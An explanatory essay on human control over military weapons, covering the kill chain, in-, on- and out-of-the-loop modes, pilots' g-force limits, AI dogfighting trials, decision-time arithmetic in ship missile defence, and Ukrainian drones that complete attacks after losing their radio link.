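# Humans in military systems: physical limits and the functions of oversight

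## What does it mean for a human to be "in the loop" of a weapon?

Armed forces, engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about human control over weapons. Militaries have automated parts of their weapons since at least the nineteenth century, and sensors and software can now carry out most of an attack, including choosing the target. Some people want to remove humans from these tasks because human bodies and reaction times can no longer keep up with the machines. Others want humans to stay because somebody has to judge whether an attack is right, answer for it afterwards and stop it if it goes wrong. Both camps talk about a human "in the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack, but they do not always mean the same thing by the phrase.

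### One strike, step by step

American military manuals divide dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the regular plan, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial reference page for military readers, explains that soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain". In deliberate targeting, staff plan for targets in advance and work through much the same questions with more time.

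*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses a strike from the Kosovo air campaign to illustrate what people contribute to an attack. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E fighters set out to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia.

To *find* a target, somebody has to notice something worth attacking. To *fix* it, they establish what it is and where it is. In this case, the Air Operations Center, the headquarters that ran the air campaign, gave the crews a set of coordinates. To *track* it, they monitor its position until the attack, which is important for a radar that can drive away. The confusingly named *target* step is the decision about whether to attack, with which weapon, under which restrictions and on whose approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Air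 Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes targeting as a command function that draws on planners, intelligence staff, experienced aircrew and military lawyers.

In the *engage* step, one of the aircraft launched an AGM-130, which the second crew member flies by remote control, looking through an infrared camera in its nose. As it neared the coordinates, the crew still could not see a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer announced that he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. To *assess* the result, the crew reviewed the tape after landing. They found nothing they could positively identify as a radar, and the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church was unmistakable.

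People had acted at every earlier step of this chain, and the attack was still heading for a church. Very late in the process, a person was able to save the building because the weapon's design provided a live picture and a means of steering. In Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), an interview published by the Bundeswehr University Munich, Scharre pointed out that with many "fire-and-forget" missiles, which home in on a target by themselves, the crew cannot control or recall the weapon after launch. The Kosovo case is an anecdote with a good outcome and doesn't show how often crews catch such errors.

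### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms classify weapons by what a person can do about each attack. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop individual attacks once the system is active. Scharre compares this last arrangement to a household thermostat running while the owner is away, since the owner learns how it behaved only after coming home.

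The practical difference is how much damage a faulty system can do before somebody corrects it. If a person must approve every shot, one mistake leads to one wrong attack, and there is a pause before the next. A supervisor on the loop has to notice the fault, understand it and act, and a fast weapon may fire several times in the meantime. With humans out of the loop, the fault can continue until the weapon has finished its task or used up its ammunition. Some philosophers think the distinction also matters morally. The 2025 paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* argues for a ban on weapons with humans out of the loop, but accepts some with humans on the loop under restrictive conditions.

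These labels don't measure how sophisticated a machine is. A landmine has no computer, yet the human is out of the loop because nobody approves each explosion. Being "in the loop" also doesn't guarantee that a person can intervene late. A pilot who picks out a tank and fires a homing missile at it is in the loop, even though the pilot can't call the missile back a moment later.

### Automatic weapons since the 1980s

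The labels also describe a way of using a weapon more than the weapon itself, as air and missile defence shows. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. Its radar searches for objects, its computer works out from their movement which ones threaten the ship, and in automatic mode the gun aims and fires with no further command. Operators can turn this mode on when there are too many threats to handle one by one, and can stop it with a switch. Aegis does a similar job on a larger scale, linking a warship's radar and computers to its missiles, and its crew can also let it engage incoming threats automatically.

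Patriot, a land-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles, can have a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on its mode. In semi-autonomous mode the operator is in the loop and must approve each engagement. In auto-fire mode the operator is on the loop and only has to bring the battery from "standby" to "ready", after which it may engage any threat it detects. Bringing the battery to "ready" is therefore a preparation in semi-autonomous mode but amounts to an order to fire in auto-fire mode, and this difference contributed to the death of an American pilot in 2003.

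The choice of mode sometimes has little to do with the machine's abilities. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, fires a land version of the Phalanx gun. Its radars detect the incoming round, and its software prevents the gun from firing into a zone around any friendly aircraft. In theory it could complete the engagement alone, but an operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that the air is clear, then presses a button to authorise the shot. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, a critique of Scharre's ideas on human-machine teams, attributes this arrangement to US military doctrine, which aims to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. A weapon can also change category without anyone choosing it. If a supervised system loses contact with its supervisor and keeps firing, the human is out of the loop.

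Militaries have allowed machines to fire by themselves for decades. At least 30 countries have defensive systems with a supervised automatic mode, according to Scharre. These systems protect ships, bases and vehicles with crews in or near them, and they shoot at objects such as missiles and aircraft rather than at individual people. Someone on the spot can physically shut them down. We can therefore learn little from them about a weapon that searches a city for targets far from its operators.

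### Autonomous weapons and software that advises

Most participants now define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. This definition is functional, meaning it considers only what the weapon does. The British Ministry of Defence long preferred a more demanding definition, under which an autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent, and no existing weapon came close to meeting it. Scharre told Metis that attempts to define autonomy by a machine's intelligence are largely fruitless, because people tend to call a system "autonomous" while it seems mysterious and merely "automated" once they can see how it works. He has a point, and the functional definition has the advantage of covering weapons that already exist. It includes Phalanx in automatic mode and the Israeli Harpy, which can circle over an area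 for hours and dive on enemy radars that it detects by itself. But it is so broad that it puts a gun that shoots down shells in the same category as a drone that hunts for people.

Decision-support systems propose or rank targets or plans, and a person formally decides. Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, attributes their appeal to how quickly AI can analyse very large amounts of data, and lists logistics, recruitment and intelligence among their uses alongside targeting. In the kill chain, such software helps find, fix and track targets and prepares the decision to attack, whereas an autonomous weapon also makes that decision and engages the target.

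Defenders of current practice rely on this difference. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, a 2026 commentary, describes analysts who verify the intelligence, legal teams who review the proposed strike and commanders who make the final decision. That is a fair account of the formal procedure, but how much the commander actually decides depends on the time available and on whether the commander sees anything besides the software's output. The boundary may also be moving. Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that since April 2026 American targeting doctrine has provided for AI that initiates actions while people monitor it.

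### What the person is there to do

Terms like "in the loop" describe where a person stands in the process, but not what that person contributes. Scharre distinguishes three roles. The *essential operator* does something the weapon needs to work properly, such as steering it. The *moral agent* makes value judgements, such as whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. The *fail-safe* steps in when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances have changed since the launch.

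The officer over Serbia filled all three roles within twelve seconds. He steered the weapon, he judged that the target did not justify hitting what looked like a church, and he broke off an attack that no longer matched the plan. But people can give up one role and keep the others. A satellite-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but its crew can still fill the other two roles if they can watch the target area and abort in flight. Similarly, machines in hospitals have long kept patients on life support alive while people decide whether to continue. In airliners, the autopilot does much of the flying, and the pilots are there largely in case it fails.

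The ethics literature describes three related roles for a person in meaningful human control, a proposed standard under which a person understands, can influence and is answerable for a use of force. The *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians. The *accountability attractor* is a person whom a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon's use breaks the law. The *moral agency enactor* ensures that a human being, not a machine, makes the decision to kill. Together, the last two cover the role of Scharre's moral agent. None of the three matches his essential operator, because these ethical requirements give no reason for a person to do the aiming.

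### Two arguments about different jobs

The performance argument holds that people should be taken out of the loop because they are slower, weaker or less reliable than machines at the task. A guidance computer steers more precisely than a hand on a joystick, and an operator who picks targets one at a time can lose a ship to a salvo of missiles. At its strongest, this is a moral argument, because if a machine does the job better, insisting on a person leads to avoidable deaths, including those of civilians near a badly aimed bomb. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on whether control or certification matters more, treats this as an everyday problem for control engineers, who have to divide functions between people and automation according to the strengths and limits of each. It adds that those limits are not always clear, and gives self-driving cars as an example.

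The oversight argument holds that people should stay in the loop, however fast or slow they are, because they exercise judgment, answer for decisions and stop errors. Deciding more quickly whether to spare a church, for example, does not make the decision better. The best evidence for the argument is the way machines fail. *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) calls them "brittle" because a system can beat people at a narrow task and still fail badly in conditions outside its programming. A person can notice that an order makes no sense or that the coordinates belong to a friendly base.

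The two arguments conflict less than their supporters suggest, because the performance argument bears mainly on one of the three roles, the essential operator. Evidence that people are bad at steering missiles does not show that they are bad at deciding whether to fire them. Someone who fully accepts the performance argument can therefore hand the aiming, steering and tracking to machines and still require a person's approval, as the US military does with C-RAM.

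Scharre concedes, though, that the pressures that lead militaries to automate the operator's work can also deprive the other two roles, the moral agent and the fail-safe, of the time they need. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand a situation cannot act as a safeguard in an engagement that lasts five. Machines might also improve at judgement. Scharre thought the moral agent and the fail-safe far harder to automate than the operator, but he made that forecast in 2016, and it needs checking against newer systems. The argument for oversight also has a weakness, because it assumes that the person exercises judgement, and an operator who is nominally in the loop may approve whatever the screen proposes.

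### Present, controlling, authorising, answering

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating four different things as one. The pilot of a Reaper drone controls the aircraft with stick and rudder without being present, sometimes from the other side of the globe. The operator of a Global Hawk, a largely automated reconnaissance drone, uses a keyboard and mouse to command the flight without handling the flight controls. The table applies the distinctions to the Kosovo strike and to a ship's gun in automatic mode.

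| | What it means | Kosovo strike, 1999 | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being present | A person is physically at the weapon or the scene | The crew were in the launching aircraft, away from the target | The crew are aboard the ship |
| Controlling | A person steers the weapon or can stop it | An officer flew it until the last seconds | The computer aims and fires; an operator can switch it off |
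| Authorising | A person decides that the attack may happen | Commanders assigned the target; the crew launched, then called it off | Whoever orders the mode approves in advance every shot that fits the program |
| Answering | A person must account for the result | The crew and the commanders above them | The commander and the operators, though their shares are open to dispute |

A person can authorise an attack before the moment of firing. In a monograph on American policy, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should define human judgement across the whole engagement rather than focus on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Several people may also share the decision. Scharre told Metis that when a warship launches a cruise missile, specialists propose the target, others approve it for the target list, someone decides on the strike, planners on the ship prepare it, a commander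 authorises the launch, and another person may push the button.

Accountability is the function of oversight that depends least on touching the weapon. A commander can be hundreds of kilometres away and still be accountable for the strike. The machine cannot take over this accountability. Scharre told Stanford News (2019) that an autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle, and that the rules of war bind the humans who use it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the more pressing danger is that commanders may come to use the machine as a pretext for giving up their responsibility.

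## Where does the human body hold weapons back?

The performance argument is easiest to test in fighter aircraft, because the pilot's body goes through every turn the aircraft makes. Timothy Schultz, a historian at the US Naval War College, told the podcast War Room that aircraft soon flew so high and fast that people became "sort of the weak link". Doctors and engineers have since raised the body's limits somewhat, but those limits still affect how companies design jets, how long crews can fly them and which missions commanders consider too dangerous.

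### What a hard turn does to the pilot

Pilots measure acceleration in g, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity. In a 9 g turn, a 70 kg pilot feels as heavy as 630 kg, according to *The effects of 12 weeks of functional strength training on muscle strength*. The pilot's blood also becomes nine times heavier, and the heart has to pump it roughly 30 centimetres up to the brain. To do this, the heart must overcome the pressure of a column of blood that high, which is about 23 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) at 1 g and about 210 mmHg at 9 g. *Intraocular pressure and cerebral oxygenation during prolonged headward acceleration* puts the necessary pressure at heart level at 225 to 275 mmHg, about twice the peak pressure in a healthy adult at rest.

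When g-force leaves too little blood pressure in the head, pilots lose their peripheral vision, then their central vision, then consciousness. Sight fails first because blood entering the eye has to overcome the pressure inside the eyeball, whereas a siphon effect in the skull helps keep blood moving through the brain. The narrowing view serves as a warning if the g-force builds up slowly, but a rapid rise may give little warning. In the centrifuge data behind *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve*, people exposed to a rapid rise above 5 g passed out after 9.7 seconds on average.

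G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) lasts about 12 seconds on average and is followed by about 16 seconds of confusion, according to a review by Behm, Lawson and Martin (2026), *A century of anti-G straining maneuvers*. In that time, a jet at 900 km/h covers about seven kilometres with nobody in control. In one survey of Royal Air Force aircrew, 14.8% reported at least one blackout. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* lists lower rates for Australian (9%) and Chinese (8.2%) pilots. All three rates rely on self-reports, and Behm and colleagues note that some pilots deny having blacked out, so the true rates may be higher.

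### How far training and equipment can raise the limit

People who sit relaxed in a centrifuge tolerate about 4.5 to 6 g when the load rises gradually, according to *Combined effect of heart rate responses and the anti-G straining manoeuvre effectiveness*. Fighter crews tolerate much more. An anti-g suit, which inflates around the legs and abdomen to keep blood from pooling there, adds about 3 g. In the straining manoeuvre, pilots tense their legs and trunk, push their breath against a closed throat for three or four seconds, take a new breath in under a second and repeat. According to Behm and colleagues, this adds about 4 g when done well. Modern jets also supply breathing gas under pressure, but its benefit overlaps with that of straining, so the gains do not simply add up.

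People have tolerated up to 12 g with an anti-g suit, straining and a seat tilted back by more than 55 degrees. But a pilot that far back has trouble seeing over the nose or checking behind the aircraft, so a steep recline is hard to accept in a fighter. Behm and colleagues put the operational maximum for the next generation of jets at about 9 g and attribute this limit to the pilot, not the aircraft. Designers have little reason to build a much stronger airframe, because it would weigh more and the pilot could not withstand the extra g-forces it would allow.

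Some people would rather enhance soldiers than replace them. The best-supported way to raise g-tolerance is practice in a centrifuge. In one experiment, five weeks of practice raised relaxed tolerance to a rapid increase in g by 13% but did not raise tolerance to a gradual increase. The share of Royal Air Force aircrew reporting a blackout fell from 20.1% to 14.8% between two surveys twelve years apart. The later survey attributed the fall to centrifuge training, which is plausible, although other things may also have changed. The evidence on strength and endurance training is contradictory, and *Physical Condition Does Not Affect Gravity-Induced Loss of Consciousness* reports no effect in experienced young aviators.

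*Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) presents robotic exoskeletons as a way to reduce soldiers' injuries and fatigue. They may help someone carrying a heavy pack, but they don't stop blood from draining from a pilot's head. Enhancement has raised pilots' tolerance by a few g, and none of these methods lets them withstand anything close to the 20 g that some engineers want from uncrewed aircraft.

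### What it costs to carry a pilot

A crewed fighter needs a canopy, an ejection seat, oxygen, a pressurised cabin, displays and controls. *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a late-1990s paper by Bookstaber, says the human interface and life support take up to 40% of the aircraft's weight and volume, a figure it takes from a trade magazine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hoped at the time to build an uncrewed aircraft that weighed as little as 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes) empty and carried 2,000 pounds of weapons. The 40% is an upper bound, and some of the saving is offset by the extra sensors, computers and radio links an uncrewed aircraft needs to do what the pilot did.

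The pilot also affects the shape of the aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft needs no canopy, so it can have a smoother body that produces less drag and reflects less radar. According to *Teaching a New Dog Old Tricks* (Flade, 2000), it can also fly higher, since pressure limits keep most crewed aircraft below about 50,000 feet (15 kilometres).

Tanker aircraft can refuel a fighter repeatedly in flight, but nobody can replace its tired pilot there. Bookstaber describes rules that require eight or ten hours of rest before a mission, and amphetamines for missions of more than twelve hours. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fatigue on long flights particularly impairs vigilance and sustained attention. It also describes "unexplained physiological episodes" in modern jets, which seem to arise when the oxygen system, tight equipment, g-forces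 and workload interact. Aircraft without a crew avoid these problems.

A much larger estimate appears in *AI-controlled fighter jets may be closer than we think* (Dawson, 2025), which Asia Times reprinted. It says that pilots may reduce a fighter's "kinematic performance", meaning its ability to manoeuvre, accelerate and hold high speeds, by as much as 80%. Dawson acknowledges that the figure may be disputed and names no source for it, so it should count as unsupported. It is also hard to interpret. If it referred to turning, a jet that pulls 9 g with a pilot would have to pull 45 g without one, but Bookstaber reports that normal turbine engines lose their round shape and fail above 20 g.

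A limit of 20 g would still be a large improvement over 9 g. The radius of a level turn is v² / (g√(n² − 1)), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and n is the load in g. At 900 km/h, a 9 g turn has a radius of about 710 metres and reverses the aircraft's direction in nine seconds. A 20 g turn has a radius of about 320 metres and reverses it in four seconds. But the wings would have to produce lift equal to twenty times the aircraft's weight, which requires a stronger and heavier structure. The drag caused by lift rises with the square of the load, so it would be nearly five times as high as at 9 g, and the aircraft would quickly lose speed.

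The value of a tighter turn depends on how aircraft fight. Bookstaber argues that a pilot's eyesight adds little because modern pilots rarely see their opponents and try to shoot from beyond visual range. If he is right, tight turns also matter less, at least for getting into a firing position. They could still help an aircraft dodge missiles, and Flade cites engineers who thought an aircraft capable of 20 g turns could out-turn them. But missiles don't carry pilots either, so their designers can respond by making them turn harder.

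### The case for an empty cockpit

Elon Musk gave the best-known version of the conclusion when he said at the 2020 Air Warfare Symposium that "the fighter jet era has passed". The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by a Spanish fighter pilot at a NATO-accredited think tank, quotes him and disagrees. Musk's statement is a prediction without reasons, but there is a serious argument for at least part of it.

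I think the strongest part of that argument concerns the people on board more than the turns.

 

An enemy can kill or capture a crew. Flade lists American aircraft lost over Libya, Lebanon and Yugoslavia and argues that dead and captured aviators strongly affect a country's politics. If an uncrewed aircraft can do the same job, sending a crewed one risks lives for no military benefit. The Stimson Center's *America's New Stealth Jets Don't Need Pilots* applies this reasoning to most flights over enemy territory.

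Cost and pilot shortages strengthen the case for uncrewed aircraft. Dawson cites a 2011 study in which a surveillance drone cost roughly half as much over its lifetime as a comparable crewed aircraft, and notes that NATO air forces are short of trained pilots. Air forces must train each pilot separately, but they can copy software to every aircraft in the fleet. Fortune (2024) reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, said smaller, cheaper uncrewed jets were the way ahead.

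In *The AI aircraft debate rages, but both sides are wrong* (2025), Bruno, then head of the rocket company United Launch Alliance, wants designers to stop copying crewed aircraft. He imagines an aircraft built for 20 g that needs no runway, because a solid rocket motor fires it out of a canister and it lands in a net. He would send such aircraft to destroy the enemy's air force at the start of a war, but would leave the support of ground troops to pilots, because he considers their judgement and flexibility better suited to it.

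### Software in the dogfight

In 2020, DARPA tested whether software could fly a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. For the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight companies wrote programs that fought one another in a simulator at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) explains that the most advanced programs learned by reinforcement learning. They played simulated fights against themselves, faster than real time, and came to favour the moves that earned rewards. The winning program then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset. It won every engagement, and beat the pilot faster than it had beaten the rival programs.

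The conditions favoured the software. It received the opponent's exact position, speed and direction as data, while the pilot had to work these out by looking. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, Browne, Harp and colleagues consider this the critical flaw, because real sensors show phantom aircraft, miss real ones and confuse friends with enemies. The program also ran on a rack of computers and servers that would not have fitted in a fighter. The pilot sat in a simulator and felt no g-forces. The result is therefore evidence that software can react faster and aim more precisely when it knows where everything is, but not evidence about the body's limits.

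Software was soon flying real aircraft as well. In 2021, the US Air Force's Skyborg program flew two types of drone that stayed within their assigned airspace, followed navigation commands and manoeuvred together, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, was used for the harder task of close combat. Its software was trained in a simulator, tested in flight and then trained further on the flight data. In 2023, it flew a practice dogfight against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, so the tests could not explore turns that a human body would not survive. The flights were also planned exercises, with few of the surprises of a war.

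Browne and colleagues, four US Air Force officers, doubt that more testing will soon close the gap. They argue that software perceives confused situations poorly, that nobody can collect realistic training data before a war begins, and that an enemy can fool the software with simple tricks. Dawson gives the example of tyres laid on an aircraft, which can defeat image recognition. The officers' comparison with self-driving cars is weaker. Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers in several American cities when their article appeared in 2025, though they claim that such companies have yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles. Their point about enemies still holds, since other road users rarely try to deceive a car. One of the four, Michael Byrnes, appears to be the officer whose earlier design for an uncrewed dogfighter featured in The Week's *This laser-armed drone could blow fighter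 jets out of the sky*. At that time, that officer expected computers to beat pilots at every step of a fight.

### Uncrewed wingmen and failed predictions

The US Air Force has so far chosen to supplement its crewed fighters with drones instead of replacing the pilots. These drones, called collaborative combat aircraft, accompany a crewed jet and carry extra sensors, jammers or weapons. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in the second half of 2025. European Security & Defence's *CCAs, RCS, loyal wingmen and effectors* (2025) gives them a range of at least 1,296 kilometres and reports that pilots of existing fighters will control them from tablets, starting with the F-22. Lockheed Martin is developing a competitor called Vectis, which Built In's *AI Fighter Jets Are Here* describes as able to fly alone or with crewed aircraft such as the F-35. In September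 2026, Chan and colleagues still described next-generation fighters, including their teamwork with drones, as not yet operational in mature form.

People have prematurely announced the end of the fighter pilot many times, beginning in 1957 by Dawson's account. Bookstaber thought the United States could have an operational fleet of uncrewed combat aircraft by 2010. Flade predicted that by 2016 such aircraft would far surpass the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, and make it obsolete at the start of its service life. Scientific American's *Future "Top Guns" Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft* recounts that in 2015 Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter his department bought, while the Air Force's chief of staff, Mark Welsh, expected to keep pilots in cockpits for the foreseeable future. In 2025, the Air Force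 announced the F-47, a new crewed fighter.

These failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but they don't show that pilots will never be replaced. The forecasters were right that uncrewed aircraft have physical advantages, but they underestimated how long it would take to replace the work a pilot does. Software has also improved a great deal since most of them wrote.

The American air war in Vietnam is a more specific warning. In the 1960s, planners expected radar and guided missiles to make dogfighting obsolete. As Herr recounts, the US military largely stopped teaching specialised air-combat tactics and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. In the first half of the air war, the Navy and the Air Force lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Air Force then worked on its missiles and aircraft, while the Navy founded the TOPGUN school to give its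 pilots realistic practice. From 1970 to 1973, the Navy shot down more than twelve aircraft for each one it lost, and the Air Force's ratio did not improve.

Herr concludes that human skill mattered more than the planners had thought. The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled experiment, because the two services flew different aircraft and missions. It also concerns a decision to neglect training before the new weapons had been proven in combat. An air force would repeat that mistake if it retired its pilots because of simulator victories, but not if it tested uncrewed aircraft alongside trained crews.

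### A pilot on the ground can still decide

Even if uncrewed fighters eventually outperform crewed ones, that would only be a reason to move the pilot out of the aircraft, not to remove human control over its weapons. A Reaper pilot feels no g-forces, needs no ejection seat and cannot die when an enemy shoots the aircraft down, yet still decides whether to fire. Dawson makes the same point about a future fleet of remotely piloted jets, whose weapons people would still control. Fighter pilots already authorise the launch of missiles that then make turns no human could survive.

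Early advocates of uncrewed aircraft accepted this separation. Bookstaber expected the aircraft to fly largely by themselves but wrote that a human operator would have to confirm the release of weapons. Flade expected operators to keep full control for another ten to fifteen years because they contributed judgement and moral qualities. The limits of blood pressure, oxygen and crew endurance are reasons to take people out of the aircraft. Removing them from the decision as well requires a different argument, for example that enemies will jam the radio link or that the signal will arrive too late.

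Operators on the ground still face some bodily limits. Herr describes an Air Force study in which service members watched a screen for small aircraft icons flying towards or away from each other. Their accuracy fell by about 5% every ten minutes, to 85% of the initial level after forty minutes. Drone crews in air-conditioned rooms therefore need breaks too. But a fresh operator can take over a drone in mid-flight, which is impossible in a single-seat fighter.

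## When is there too little time, or too weak a radio link, for a person to decide?

A pilot on the ground can decide about an attack only while the radio link works and there is time to think. Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Speed and numbers reduce the time available for each decision. Small size matters mainly because small weapons are cheap enough to buy in bulk and often fly low, where hills and buildings block their signals.

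A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, makes the same claim as this forecast, but about the present. It uses the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The author argues that AI can shorten the first two steps to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides. In the author's view, this makes the human "the limitation", and an opponent who lets machines decide would be faster by orders of magnitude.

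The author still concludes that people should keep most decisions, including those in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics, and argues for removing people only from contests in which speed settles the outcome. In September, War Room (2026) published a blunter version of the argument, that people working with AI will almost certainly not cope with high-intensity warfare. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, start from the same observation and reach nearly the opposite view. They expect technology to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but think deciding will still need a person's judgement and experience. If machines save time on the other steps, commanders can spend some of it on deciding.

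How much a person's decision time matters depends on how long everything else takes. A small drone flying at 100 km/h needs twelve minutes to reach a target 20 kilometres away, so ten seconds of thought lengthen the attack by less than 2%. A ship under missile attack may have only half a minute to respond, so taking ten seconds to decide could be fatal.

### How long people need

In a simple reaction, an adult takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on. In a choice reaction, where each of several lights has its own button, the response typically takes 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, and longer as the number of options grows. These are rounded textbook values for people waiting for the signal in a laboratory. An operator who approves whatever the screen proposes can work at roughly this pace.

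An operator needs more time to judge whether the proposal is right. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, bases its estimate on studies of drivers who resume control of a self-driving car. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less.

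The group proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. By its own evidence, many people would still be working out what is happening when the five seconds ended. The group also cites research in which position reports ten seconds old made it harder to tell friends from enemies, as a reason to keep the delay short. But that research concerns outdated information, and a machine can keep updating the positions while a person thinks.

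Drivers only have to keep a car on the road, so their times are best read as a lower bound on how long a military judgement takes. The officer over Serbia had about nine seconds, and he only had to notice that the picture did not match the plan. A judgement about likely civilian harm can take hours or days, because somebody may first have to find out who is in the building.

### A missile comes over the horizon

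The defence of a warship is the best case for the claim that people are too slow. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. A radar can see it from a distance of about

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the way the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. The following example is illustrative and does not describe a particular ship. With a radar 25 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the formula gives 4.12 × (5 + 2.24), or about 29.8 kilometres.

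Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 10 kilometres from the ship. The radar and its computer need 5 seconds to detect and track the missile, and the ship's interceptor flies at 900 m/s.

| | Missile at 850 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from 29.8 km to 10 km | 23 s | 66 s |
| Radar and computer detect and track it | 5 s | 5 s |
| Interceptor flies 10 km | 11 s | 11 s |
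| Time left for a person | about 7 s | about 50 s |

Against a single missile, a well-trained operator could make a hurried decision even in the fast case. But if eight missiles appear at once and each approval takes 3 seconds, approving all eight interceptors takes 24 seconds, which fits into 50 seconds but not into the 7 available in the fast case. The operator can then approve only two in time. The eighth interceptor would meet its missile about 2.7 kilometres from the ship, about three seconds before impact, too late for a second shot.

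Simonetti and Tripodi's argument implies that machines can also give the operator more time. If the computer needed 1 second instead of 5, the operator would have 11 seconds. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres for the same missile. That would leave about four minutes, if the radar could pick out the missile at that distance and send the data to the ship. The crew could also approve all eight interceptors with one command, or switch on an automatic mode beforehand, as Phalanx and Aegis crews can.

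Some defences act far faster than a person can react, so nobody could approve or stop the shot. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, destroy incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles in milliseconds, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group would exempt such systems from its five-second rule because physics determines the time available and the target is a projectile already in flight. It would also exempt defences against mortar shells, where a human decision is difficult but not always impossible. American C-RAM crews approve each engagement in the few seconds they have.

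### How jamming led to drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, the usual obstacle is the radio link. A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to its pilot, who steers it by sending commands back. A jammer overpowers these signals with radio noise. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes the video link as the weaker of the two and adds that interference with the commands has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones.

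A drone's link to its pilot tends to fail just before impact. Ordinary radio control needs a fairly clear line between the two, and trees or buildings can block it as the drone descends towards its target. Satellite links can also fail at this stage. The Hornet attack drone communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive or a sharp turn can make its antenna lose the satellites, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays an interview from Business Insider.

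Engineers responded by making the drone steer itself over the last part of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) dates the effort on both sides to at least mid-2023. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, finds it on the video and marks it. Software stores the image, tracks it from frame to frame and corrects the course, even if the target moves. If the link fails, the drone continues towards whatever the pilot marked.

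Drones can also navigate without satellite signals. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that compares the ground below with stored satellite images. When it loses the satellite signal, it can return home or fly on until the signal comes back. A designer therefore doesn't have to let an attack continue when a drone loses contact.

The military benefit appears to be large. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without such guidance. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones with autonomous navigation reach their targets in 70 to 80% of attempts, compared with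 10 to 20% without it, so units can use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who want the technology to succeed.

But nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. CSIS puts the usual distance for recognising a target at about 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 in good conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 to 72 seconds to cover that distance. A civilian car could pull up next to the target in that time, and the pilot might not see it. Crews of fire-and-forget missiles have long accepted the same risk.

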